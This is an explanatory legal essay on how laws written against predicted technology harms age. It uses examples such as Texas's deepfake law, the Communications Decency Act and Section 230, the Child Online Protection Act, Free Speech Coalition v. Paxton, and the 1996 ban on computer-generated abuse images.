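# How laws written against predicted AI harms age when the harms take another form

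## How a law can miss the harm it was written for

Legislatures sometimes pass a law against a harm that is still rare because they expect a new technology to make it common. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), for example, made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or sway the result. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not, but the Texas law covered only videos. It would not have applied to someone who faked a candidate's voice and played the recording to voters over the telephone, though the deception could have been just as effective.

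A statute like this is an anticipatory law, meaning one that a legislature passes mainly against a harm it expects but that is not yet widespread. Most laws contain some guess about the future, so the difference from ordinary legislation is one of degree, but legislators have few or no real cases in front of them when they choose the words of an anticipatory law. The other common name, preemptive law, invites confusion in the United States, where federal preemption is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. That rule matters a good deal in AI policy. Herbosch (2026), for example, examines a recurring US proposal for a moratorium on state AI regulation, which would stop a state law whether or not the forecast behind it was sound.

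A law written against a predicted AI harm ages as the gap grows between what its words cover and the harm lawmakers meant it to prevent. The words stay fixed while the technology, its users and their habits change.

### From a forecast to a statute

A forecast about a technology usually takes the form of a short story. An invented example is that criminal gangs will use voice-cloning software to phone old people, pose as a grandchild in trouble and ask for money. A legislator who wants to forbid this must turn the story into terms a court can apply, and the story contains at least five guesses.

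| Guess in the forecast | Words in the statute | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | "obtains a payment" | a caller who wants a password |
| By what tool | "speech generated by artificial intelligence" | a recording spliced by hand |
| Through which channel | "by means of a telephone call" | a voice message in a chat app |
| Who will do it | "a member of a criminal organisation" | a nephew acting alone |
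| Whom it will hurt | "a person aged 65 or over" | a young clerk who obeys the "boss" |

Each of these phrases makes the offence clearer, which makes the law easier to obey and violations easier to prove. The problem arises when a later case matches the predicted harm in every respect that matters but doesn't fit one of the definitions.

*Structuring Techlaw*, by the legal scholars Crootof and Ard, traces such failures to unforeseen artifacts, actors and activities, with examples from real statutes for each. The drafters of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did not expect people to play music on computers, so the Act excluded sound recordings saved to a hard drive. It therefore did not cover MP3 players, which copied their music from hard drives. Less than six years after Congress passed the Act, it had no practical effect. Lawmakers can also fail to predict who will act. Many US privacy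 laws cover named kinds of organisation, such as libraries or "financial institutions", and so miss companies that gather the same information from people's browsing and apps.

Some laws rest on an assumption so basic that nobody recognises it as a guess, such as the assumption that a vehicle will have a person in charge of it. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out, and the traffic law of many states makes it an offence to leave a car unattended. A change in people's habits can also make a legal definition outdated. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 required a warrant for unread email that had been on a server for less than 180 days, but only an administrative subpoena for anything older. Crootof and Ard think this distinction may have made sense when people downloaded their mail and deleted the server's copy.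 It stopped making sense once storage became cheap and most people no longer deleted anything.

Those statutes rested largely on assumptions about the world at the time. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is a better guide to anticipatory law, because its ban on tools for breaking copy protection rested on a prediction. Congress expected pirates to sell "black box" devices. According to Crootof and Ard, the devices never appeared, and hackers posted decryption code on the internet instead. The ban still covered the code, since Congress had written it to apply to any technology, product, service, device or component made for the purpose. But this led to a dispute Congress had not foreseen, because code, unlike a box, has a claim to be speech. No member of Congress had argued that the tool itself might be constitutionally protected, so the court that first upheld the ban had to work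 through that question without help from the legislators.

Drafters can also remove a prediction from a bill before it causes problems. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the 2019 bill, a revised version no longer required the video to be "created with artificial intelligence", so the ban also covered video doctored with ordinary editing software. The revised bill still assumed that the harm would come through video.

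### Too narrow, locked in, over-fitted

A law is too narrow when its definitions leave out the form the harm takes. Suppose a legislature fears that delivery drones will film people through their bedroom windows, and forbids "filming a private home from an unmanned aircraft". The law would not apply if the pictures leaked from robot vacuum cleaners instead.

Lock-in is the tendency of a rule to stay in force after the reasons for it have gone, because repealing it takes more effort than leaving it alone. Suppose a law puts a trained attendant on every driverless bus in case the software fails. Fifteen years later the software hardly ever fails, but the attendants and the firms that train them still care a great deal about the rule, and no passenger cares enough to campaign against it. Crootof and Ard describe a real case in international law. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines,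 like surface warships, to secure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. Submarines have no room for passengers, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. It technically still binds the states that signed.

Over-fitting means building a law so closely around one detailed forecast that it fails if any detail turns out to be wrong. The term comes from statistics, where an over-fitted model follows its sample so closely that it predicts new data badly. Suppose a legislature expects pupils to cheat by wearing camera glasses that send exam questions to a chatbot. It sets up a register of such glasses, installs signal blockers in exam halls and hires inspectors. Pupils instead use chatbots to cheat on their coursework at home. However broadly the law defined "glasses", it would not cover this cheating, because the whole scheme assumed an exam hall.

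A detailed law is riskier because it depends on more guesses. If a law works only when five guesses all come true, and each has an 80% chance independently of the rest, the law has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. With three guesses, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real guesses tend to come true or fail together, which makes the true chance higher, but adding a condition can never raise it.

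The obvious way to fix a law that is too narrow is to describe the conduct and its effect, whatever tool is used. Lawyers call this technology-neutral wording, as opposed to technology-specific wording, which names the tool or medium. Crootof and Ard treat the two as ends of a scale and give the example of a park rule that might forbid using an AK-47, using guns, using weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each broader version closes gaps, but it also leaves more of the decision to police and judges and covers more conduct that nobody wanted to forbid, arguably including cricket in the last version.

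Widening a law also makes lock-in more harmful. A broad statute that has outlived its reasons keeps binding people, whereas a stale narrow one does little harm because almost nothing falls under it any more. Crootof and Ard remark that technology-specific rules can expire in practice without a formal end date. Simply making laws easy to amend isn't safe either, because a legislature that patches its law after every reported incident will soon have one over-fitted to the latest incident.

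### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies that sentence to AI.

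*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, too many other things depended on the car for it to be changed easily. Collingridge called these two problems the "prediction horn" and the "control horn" of the dilemma. Anticipatory laws are written while a technology is still easy to control, which makes them prone to bad predictions.

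Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help much, and instead advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect remedies such as keeping several technical options open. Legislatures can follow Collingridge's advice by adding sunset or review clauses to laws. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires an official evaluation by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the evaluation finds. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends periodic reviews of legal definitions, so that regulators can update how they interpret a term without amending the statute.

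Croy objected that following this advice still requires some prediction. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that exhaust fumes were the thing to monitor. Croy thought that most technologies allow some prediction. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. The objection seems right, and it applies to statutes too, because a review clause is of little use if the legislature has no idea what the reviewers should count.

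The dilemma is also weaker in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety regulation, credits industrial democracies with considerable success over four decades, much of it with new machines that posed familiar dangers. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an invention, or where the invention is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Faked election recordings fit both descriptions, since the damage depends on who sends them and what voters believe.

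*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes anticipatory governance, which uses horizon scanning, trend analysis and scenarios to reduce uncertainty before officials decide. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues instead that legislators cannot know enough, so a statute aimed at a new technology turns their temporary guesses into binding rules. Dickinson thinks courts should mostly rely on general law, such as the law of fraud. The paper makes a case for legislating less and picks examples to suit, but its warning about guesses holds even if some early laws are worth having.

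### The free-speech tests

In the United States, a law against faked images or online content must also survive the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts first ask whether the law singles out speech for what it is about. A city that bans all posters above a certain size regulates their form. If it bans posters about elections, it discriminates by content. If it bans only posters that criticise the mayor, it discriminates by viewpoint, which judges consider the most serious fault and almost never allow.

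A law that restricts speech based on its content usually faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. The government must prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, and few laws pass. Some kinds of speech, including fraud, defamation, true threats and obscenity, are largely outside this protection, so drafters often try to tie a new offence to one of them.

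An anticipatory law is hard to defend in court because its defenders must prove, without a record of harm, that the state has an interest at stake and that the law would serve it. Narrowness can also count against the law. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted other violent entertainment. That omission cast doubt on how serious the harm was. A ban on faked video that leaves out faked audio is open to the same objection.

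A law has the opposite fault, overbreadth, when it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully forbid. Unusually, courts allow a challenge on this ground even from a defendant whose own speech the state could punish, because the law's existence might frighten other people into silence. If the challenge succeeds, the court can block enforcement against everyone.

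A law can be vague in two ways, according to the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Dickinson quotes. It may give people too little notice of what it prohibits, or give the police too little guidance on when to enforce it. Kerr was writing about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and financial systems. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and once office workers had computers, prosecutors could read those words to cover an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email.

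The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons. It held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only when they obtain information they have no right to at all. The majority interpreted the statute rather than striking it down as vague, but warned that the rejected reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary users. The dissenters objected that the majority was judging what Congress meant in the 1980s by the way people use computers now.

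## The Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the Child Online Protection Act of 1998

In February 1996, Congress passed its first law on internet content, the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to let anyone under 18 see "indecent" material online. The Supreme Court struck down this ban, the central part of the law, in June 1997. Congress passed the narrower Child Online Protection Act in 1998, but judges blocked it before anyone could enforce it. In 2025, however, the Court upheld a Texas law with the same aim, which raises the question of whether the two federal laws were wrong or only too early. Section 230, a short provision that Congress passed alongside the 1996 ban, is still in force.

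### What Congress feared

James Exon, the Nebraska senator who sponsored the Communications Decency Act, feared that children would come across hardcore pornography online. Elon University quotes him as saying that the worst of it was "only a few click-click-clicks away from any child on the Internet". In a later defence of the act, he compared this easy access to letting a child browse through an adult bookstore.

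Exon's main exhibit was a "blue book" of downloaded pornographic pictures, printed in colour, which he showed to colleagues on the Senate floor. *From the Senate floor* (Thaler, 1995) reported that Senator Patrick Leahy wanted Congress to study the internet before regulating it. The Senate instead adopted Exon's amendment on 14 June 1995, by 84 votes to 16, after about an hour's debate and no hearings. According to Cox (2020), a study found that 52% of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection. Christopher Cox wrote the rival bill in the House of Representatives, so he is not a neutral source, but the lack of hearings also troubled the Supreme Court.

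Public alarm grew when an academic study appeared to show that the internet was full of pornography. *The Return of Age Verification Laws*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the study as an undergraduate paper with serious flaws in its method, and notes that *Time* magazine put a shocked child on its cover in July 1995. The cover appeared a month after the Senate's vote, so it can't explain that vote, but it came before the two houses agreed on a final text.

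Exon's pictures showed that pornography was online, but not how often children saw it by accident, which was the harm he described. In 1996, a federal court in Philadelphia heard evidence on this question and found that users seldom came across such material by accident and that warnings preceded almost all sexually explicit images.

Congress took its model from the regulation of radio and television. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court had allowed the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, to act against a radio station for airing a comedian's monologue about seven "dirty words". The commission called such material "indecent", meaning offensive but not obscene. Exon's original bill would have let the commission write rules for the internet too. Cox thinks many senators failed to see how different the internet, where every user could also be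 a broadcaster, was from a few networks with a passive audience.

### The offences and the defences

The Communications Decency Act created two main offences. The first was knowingly sending an "obscene or indecent" message to someone under 18. The second was sending minors material that depicted "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in a way that was "patently offensive" by community standards, or displaying it where they could see it. Each violation carried up to two years in prison. Federal law already made it a crime to send obscene messages, so the dispute was about material that adults had a constitutional right to see.

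The act also gave a defense to anyone who had, in good faith, taken reasonable and effective steps to keep minors away, or who had required proof of age, such as a credit card. Congress was relying on technology that did not yet exist for most of the internet.

### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued immediately. Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* reproduces much of the opinion, which Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices.

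Stevens first rejected the comparison with broadcasting. The Court had allowed closer control of radio and television because government had always regulated them, frequencies were scarce, and programmes could reach people at home who had not sought them out. None of this was true of the internet. About 40 million people used it, the government expected 200 million by 1999, and anyone with a telephone line could reach a worldwide audience. Online speech therefore deserved full protection, and a ban based on its content had to meet a demanding test.

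The act's wording made that test harder to pass. Congress had not defined "indecent" or "patently offensive", and had used the two terms in different provisions without explaining how they were related. The government replied that "patently offensive" came from the Court's own definition of obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). But under *Miller*, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows in a patently offensive way sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, and lacks serious value. Congress had copied only part of the second condition. Stevens asked whether someone could safely post a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape. The reliance on "community standards" also made the act harder to defend, because a message available nationwide would have to meet the standards of the most easily offended community.

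The defences did not help, because the trial court had found no effective way to check the age of people using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. Websites could check ages, but most non-commercial speakers could not afford to. If one person in a chat room of a hundred was 17, anyone who knew this and made an indecent remark would commit a crime, so all the adults would have to speak as if to a child. An opponent could silence the group by logging on and announcing that a minor was present. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) later called the age-check defence "illusory" for these reasons.

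Finally, the government had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children as well. Stevens pointed to filters, programs that parents can install to block sexual material on a child's computer. The trial court had found that reasonably effective filters would "soon be widely available". The judges therefore relied on a forecast when they counted filters against the act, but they did not credit the act with age checks that might become common later. The government's burden of proof explains the difference, but it meant that a law written early had to be judged on the technology of its first year.

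### O'Connor's "adult zones"

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, saw the act as an attempt to create "adult zones" on the internet. States had long kept minors out of bars and adult shows. O'Connor argued that such zoning works in the physical world because a show takes place at a physical location and a customer can't entirely hide being a child. Online, people could conceal their identity and age.

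O'Connor expected this to change, because people could build barriers in cyberspace. Some websites already used "gateway" technology, which asked for a credit card or adult identification number much as a bouncer asks for a driving licence. In 1997 this technology was only becoming feasible for chat rooms and newsgroups, and O'Connor noted that filters weren't widely used either. She therefore agreed that the ban on display was unconstitutional for the time being.

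O'Connor dissented on the remaining offences. She would have let the government prosecute an adult who sent indecent messages knowing that every recipient was a minor, since this would not restrict conversation between adults. A narrower act of this kind would have covered an adult who sought out a child online, a more direct danger than the accidental discovery that worried Exon. Responding to the Philadelphia court's findings, Exon called the internet "infinitely changeable" and argued that the lack of age checks was not a permanent obstacle.

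### The 1998 act and the case for filters

The Child Online Protection Act addressed several of Stevens's objections. It covered only material posted on the World Wide Web for commercial purposes, not email or chat rooms. It replaced "indecent" with "harmful to minors", which it defined by adapting all three *Miller* conditions to children under 17. Offenders faced up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Requiring proof of age, such as a credit card, was again a defence.

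A federal judge in Philadelphia blocked the Child Online Protection Act soon after it passed. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2002 over community standards, and in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) it left the injunction in place by five votes to four. The government agreed that strict scrutiny applied, so the main question was whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought that filters probably would. Filters let adults without children browse freely, and they could block foreign sites, which US prosecutors would struggle to reach. One witness had estimated that 40% of the material harmful to minors came from abroad.

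Kennedy also cited a commission that Congress had set up under the 1998 act. The commission scored filters run by internet providers at 7.4 for effectiveness and filters on the family computer at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult identification numbers and 5.5 for credit-card checks. These scores were the commission's own ratings and did not measure how much pornography children actually saw. Still, the government could hardly dismiss them, because Congress had created the commission to evaluate such methods.

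Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent joined by Rehnquist and O'Connor, objected that filters were no alternative to the act. Parents could already buy them when Congress passed it, and Congress had acted because they weren't enough. Filters missed some pornography, blocked some innocent material, cost money and depended on parents to install them. His objection seems fair, because a rule for websites also covers children whose parents never turn on a filter. The majority replied that the government could encourage parents to use filters, and that nobody had shown filters to be less effective than threatening websites with prosecution.

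By 2004 the evidence was more than five years old, so the Court sent the case back for a trial on newer facts. In 2007 Judge Lowell Reed found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material, and made the injunction permanent. An appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2009. No prosecutor ever used the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* summarises the earlier findings more cautiously, saying that filters were less burdensome than the age checks of the time and "potentially more effective". Smartphones were then in their first years, and neither side's evidence measured how children would use them.

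### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Texas passed its own law, H.B. 1181, in 2023. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), it applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify that every visitor is at least 18, using government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. At least 21 other states had passed similar laws by the time of the decision.

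| | Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Texas H.B. 1181, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone online | Commercial speakers on the Web | Commercial sites above the one-third threshold |
| Material | "Indecent" or "patently offensive" | Obscene by a standard adapted to minors | Obscene by a standard adapted to minors |
| Age check | A defence at trial | A defence at trial | The duty itself |
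| Penalty | Up to two years in prison | Up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine | Up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors get in |
| Outcome | Struck down in 1997 | Never enforced | Upheld in 2025 |

The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because filters would restrict speech less. The appeals court let it stand under the most lenient test, which requires only that a law have a rational basis. The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the state need not choose the least restrictive means. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had been in the majority against the 1998 act in 2004, wrote the opinion.

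Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age, as shops do. Because adults have no right to avoid the check, he considered the burden on their right to see the material incidental. The new test allows a state to pass over a less restrictive method, so the question that had defeated the 1998 act, whether filters would work as well or better, became almost irrelevant.

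Thomas distinguished the older cases in two ways. First, the federal laws were bans and the Texas law was not. Under the 1998 act, prosecutors could charge a website that checked every visitor's age, leaving it to prove its defence at trial. In Texas the state must prove that the site failed to check. Second, the internet had changed. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access at home, mostly over slow telephone connections. In 2019 the website Pornhub alone published 1.36 million hours of new video, and by 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone. The U.S. Supreme Court called it "misleading in the extreme" to assume that the earlier rulings had covered such circumstances.

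Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Court had faced this question four times, in two cases about the internet, one about telephone messages and one about cable television, and had applied strict scrutiny each time. Kagan called the 1998 act "a near-twin" of the Texas law because a site that verified ages escaped liability under both. She thought the same test should apply whether a law banned speech or burdened it. She argued that the Texas law did burden speech, since visitors had to reveal an interest in pornography to a website that might sell the information or lose it to hackers, and verification cost at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks.

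Kagan thought the Texas law might survive strict scrutiny, because filters might no longer work as well as age checks. The dissenters wanted Texas to prove that. They disagreed with the majority less about whether technology had changed than about whether the state had to show what difference the change made.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Calvert (2025) reads it as narrow, applying only to sites where such material makes up more than a third of the content. Vera Eidelman, who represented the challengers, stresses in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* how far it departs from the early internet cases.

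### Wrong, or too early?

The 1996 act was mostly wrong from the start. Better age checks would have solved the chat room problem, but Congress had also forbidden anyone to show a 17-year-old "indecent" material of serious value, such as frank advice about contraception. Even the 2025 majority, which was friendly to age checks, repeated that the act's terms reached far beyond obscenity. Those terms would still be too broad today. Congress had over-fitted the act to broadcasting, where programmes were intrusive and a vague standard was workable for a small number of licensed stations.

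The 1998 act was arguably ahead of its time, more so than the 1996 act. Its definition of forbidden material was close to the one Texas used, and the Court upheld the Texas law partly because of what teenagers could now find on their phones. But changes in age-check technology don't explain the different results very well. The 2025 majority noted that commercial pornography sites were already using credit cards to check ages in the 1990s, and that by 1999 users of tens of thousands of sites had verified their ages through outside services. The checks therefore existed for the kind of business that the 1998 act covered. By 2025, the scale of children's access had changed, and so had the test that the Court applied.

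Drafting also played a part. If Congress had made failure to check ages part of the offence, Thomas would have lost his main ground for calling the 1998 act a ban. It is only a guess that the act would then have survived in 2004, because the government had conceded that strict scrutiny applied, but Congress could easily have made the change without forecasting anything.

Delay has also changed the facts that courts consider. A column in Communications of the ACM, written before the 2025 ruling, pointed out that some new state laws left enforcement to private lawsuits, which made them hard to challenge in advance. Websites complied or left those states rather than risk ruinous damages. As more of them adopted age checks, it became harder to argue that such checks were impractical. Compliance with a law can therefore help persuade judges to uphold it later, whether or not the law protects anyone.

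The Texas law can also become outdated. It explicitly excludes search engines, and most social media sites fall below the one-third threshold. The challengers argued that children often find pornography on these sites. The Court answered that under intermediate scrutiny a state need not address a whole problem at once. A narrow law is therefore easier to defend in court, but it doesn't protect a child who finds the same video on a site it doesn't cover.

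### The provision that survived

Section 230 addressed a much smaller problem. In the early 1990s, companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy ran online bulletin boards. A New York court held that CompuServe wasn't liable as a publisher for its customers' posts because it did not control them. In May 1995 another New York court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, in a case about an anonymous post that accused an investment firm of fraud. Prodigy had presented itself as a family service and set rules against insulting posts. The judge treated this as the work of a publisher, so the safest course for any company was to remove nothing.

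Cox read about the Prodigy case in the news and wrote a bill with Ron Wyden, a Democratic congressman from Oregon. Its two main rules were that no provider of an online service should count as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else supplied, and that no provider should be liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Cox and Wyden also hoped to encourage filters, which courts later preferred to the 1998 act. They offered the bill as an alternative to Exon's, and the House approved it 420 to 4.

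The two bills became law together because senators who had voted for Exon's amendment did not want to be seen changing their minds about pornography. Negotiators accepted both, and legislative staff put them under the same heading. People therefore still cite Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act, although its sponsors meant it as a rebuke to that act. Section 230 is unrelated to the ban on computer-generated child sexual abuse images that Congress also passed in 1996.

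The protection soon covered far more than bulletin boards. Review sites such as Yelp, online marketplaces, video services and social networks all rely on it because they publish what their users post. Cox denies that this was an accident and notes that CompuServe already had an "electronic mall" in 1996. He also rejects the common story that Congress wanted to shelter an infant industry, and says the aim was to recognise how implausible it was to make every website monitor everything its users posted. He answers the charge that the provision was a favour to technology companies by saying that neither CompuServe nor Prodigy ever contacted him. Cox may be right about the provision's purpose, but its drafters could not have pictured most of the companies that now use it. Online services have also invoked it against a state law on election deepfakes.

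Section 230 has stretched so far in large part because of its wording. Congress defined the services it protected by their function, giving many users access to a server, rather than by device or type of business. The limit on that protection can also apply to new practices, because a service loses protection for content it helped "in whole or in part" to create or develop. Courts have applied this limit to websites whose automated features shaped what users posted.

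The same general wording leaves hard questions to judges. Gilchrist's *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States* describes *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about whether Section 230 protects a company that uses AI to recommend other people's videos. The Supreme Court disposed of the case in three pages without answering that question. The 1996 wording easily covers a service that only stores a message, but it is much harder to apply to one that writes its own answer to a user's question.

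Congress has rarely settled such points itself. The 1998 act added a duty to tell customers about parental controls, and that duty survived the litigation over the rest of the act. Congress has substantially cut Section 230's protection only once, in 2018, when it removed the protection for certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. In 2016 an appeals court had held that Section 230 shielded Backpage, a classified-advertising site that hosted sex-trafficking advertisements. Cox considers that ruling a mistake because Backpage had edited the advertisements itself, and notes that a court in the same region allowed a better-pleaded case to proceed in 2018.

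Brookings' *Twenty years after Reno v. ACLU, the long arc of internet history* (2017) concluded that government would find it hard to write broad, prescriptive rules for the internet that last. Section 230 prescribes very little, and it has lasted. But its survival is weak evidence that it still suits the internet, because its critics want opposite changes. When Cox wrote in 2020, critics on the left complained that Facebook removed too little Russian disinformation, while the Trump administration accused social media companies of censorship. Members of Congress had introduced several bills to amend Section 230, but none could easily win a majority.

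## The 1996 US ban on computer-generated child sexual abuse images

A few months after the Communications Decency Act, Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996. Federal law already banned sexual images of real children. The new act extended the ban to images made without any child, because Congress expected that computer images would soon pass for photographs. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in 2002. Computer images did become that convincing, but it took more than 25 years. The clause on altered pictures of real children, which nobody challenged, has lasted best.

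### What Congress expected

Earlier law rested on the harm done to the child in the picture. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban child sexual abuse images even when they were not legally obscene. It reasoned that making the images involves abuse, circulating them hurts the child again, and selling them encourages people to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish people for keeping the images at home.

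Congress held a hearing in 1996 and wrote 13 findings into the act. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the government's 2001 brief to the Supreme Court by Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues, drew four harms from these findings. Abusers would show artificial images to children to persuade them that sex with adults was normal. The images would also feed abusers' own desires. Collectors would swap them for real images, which would sustain the market for real ones. People caught with real images would claim that the images were artificial.

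The evidence for the first two harms came almost entirely from cases involving images of real children. A Los Angeles police unit, for example, had found such images in more than 20% of 320 investigations. Witnesses told Congress that artificial images would work just as well on a child. This is plausible, but they were predicting it rather than reporting cases.

The fourth harm depended most on the forecast. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the child is real. The Senate committee feared that realistic software would give every defendant a "built-in reasonable doubt argument". One defendant, Kimbrough, had already made this argument, and prosecutors defeated it partly by bringing to court the old magazines the pictures had been scanned from. An official warned Congress that this method would stop working because new images would not predate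 the software.

The act defined "child pornography" in four clauses.

| Clause | What it covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Images made with a real minor | Still in force |
| B | Images that are, or appear to be, of a minor | Partly struck down in 2002, rewritten in 2003 |
| C | Images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part | Never challenged in the 2002 case, still in force |
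| D | Material promoted as if it showed a minor | Struck down in 2002, replaced in 2003 |

Distribution carried up to 15 years in prison and possession up to five. The Justice Department expected a constitutional challenge. In *Criminal Resource Manual 2467*, Keeney told prosecutors to consult the department's specialists before bringing any case under the new definition. Four federal appeals courts upheld the act, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against clauses B and D in 1999.

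### Why the Supreme Court struck down clause B

The challengers in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002; opinions on FindLaw) were a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter and a photographer. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, found that clause B fitted neither of two exceptions to the First Amendment. The obscenity exception did not apply because the clause ignored whether a work had serious value. The *Ferber* exception did not apply because an image made without a child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

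Clause B's wording made the problem worse. Congress's findings described computer images "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs, but the clause covered "any visual depiction" that appeared to be of a minor, however it was made. Kennedy pointed out that it would literally cover a Renaissance painting of a myth, or a film in which adult actors played teenage lovers. He named *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, both recent Oscar winners, as films that explored such themes. The clause even covered the lawful alternative that the Court had suggested in *Ferber* for serious works, which was to use young-looking adult actors.

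Kennedy then rejected the government's four arguments about harm. An adult who shows such material to a child already commits a crime, and the government may not ban speech for adults because someone might misuse it. Nor could it ban the images for tending to encourage crime, since it had shown only a remote connection between them and later abuse. Kennedy found the market argument "somewhat implausible". He thought that if artificial images were as good as real ones, they would drive the real ones out of the market, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do. He also rejected the argument about difficulty of proof, because banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down".

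The government also pointed to a defence in the act for defendants who could prove that everyone in the picture was an adult. Kennedy answered that it did not protect people who only possessed an image or people who made one entirely on a computer. A person could therefore go to prison for making an image even after proving that no child was used to make it.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the Court should have read clause B narrowly, as a ban on hard-core images that viewers would mistake for photographs. He noted that studios had made both films Kennedy cited while the act was in force, and argued that its chilling effect on them could not have been great. That is a fair point about Hollywood, but the challengers said they had withheld some of their own work. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have struck down the ban on images of adults who look like minors and kept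 the ban on computer images. She argued that Congress need not wait for harm before legislating against it.

A narrower definition would have answered the objection about paintings and films, but it probably would not have saved the ban in 2002. Kennedy's main argument was that no child was harmed, which applies to a perfectly realistic computer image as much as to a painting.

### The future that Justice Thomas left open

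Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that clause B was invalid, but his reason depended on the evidence available at the time. He thought the government's best argument was the problem of proof. Defendants had claimed that their images were computer-made, but the government could not name one who had been acquitted on that basis, so Thomas concluded that its interest was too speculative to justify so broad a ban.

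Thomas added that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child. If that happened, he wrote, the government "should not be foreclosed" from regulating artificial images through a narrow law, such as one with a proper defence for people who had used no real child. The majority did not adopt this view, but it left undecided whether a more complete defence could save such a law.

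In the years after the ruling, proving that the children in an image were real remained manageable. Several appeals courts let juries decide this from the images themselves, without expert evidence, which worked because people could still tell real children from computer-generated ones.

### The 2003 rewrite

Congress answered with the PROTECT Act of 2003. *Senate Report 108-2*, on the bill, repeated the argument that computers had made the older laws harder to enforce. Cohen (2003) advised Congress in *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* that the only possible route the justices had explicitly left open was a ban with an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove.

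Congress narrowed clause B to digital or computer images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and it let defendants avoid conviction, even for possession, by proving that no real minor was used. It withheld this new defence from anyone charged under clause C, since the harm there does not depend on how the image was made. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may put this burden of proof on the defendant. Congress also replaced clause D with an offence of advertising or offering material as real child pornography, which the Court upheld in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

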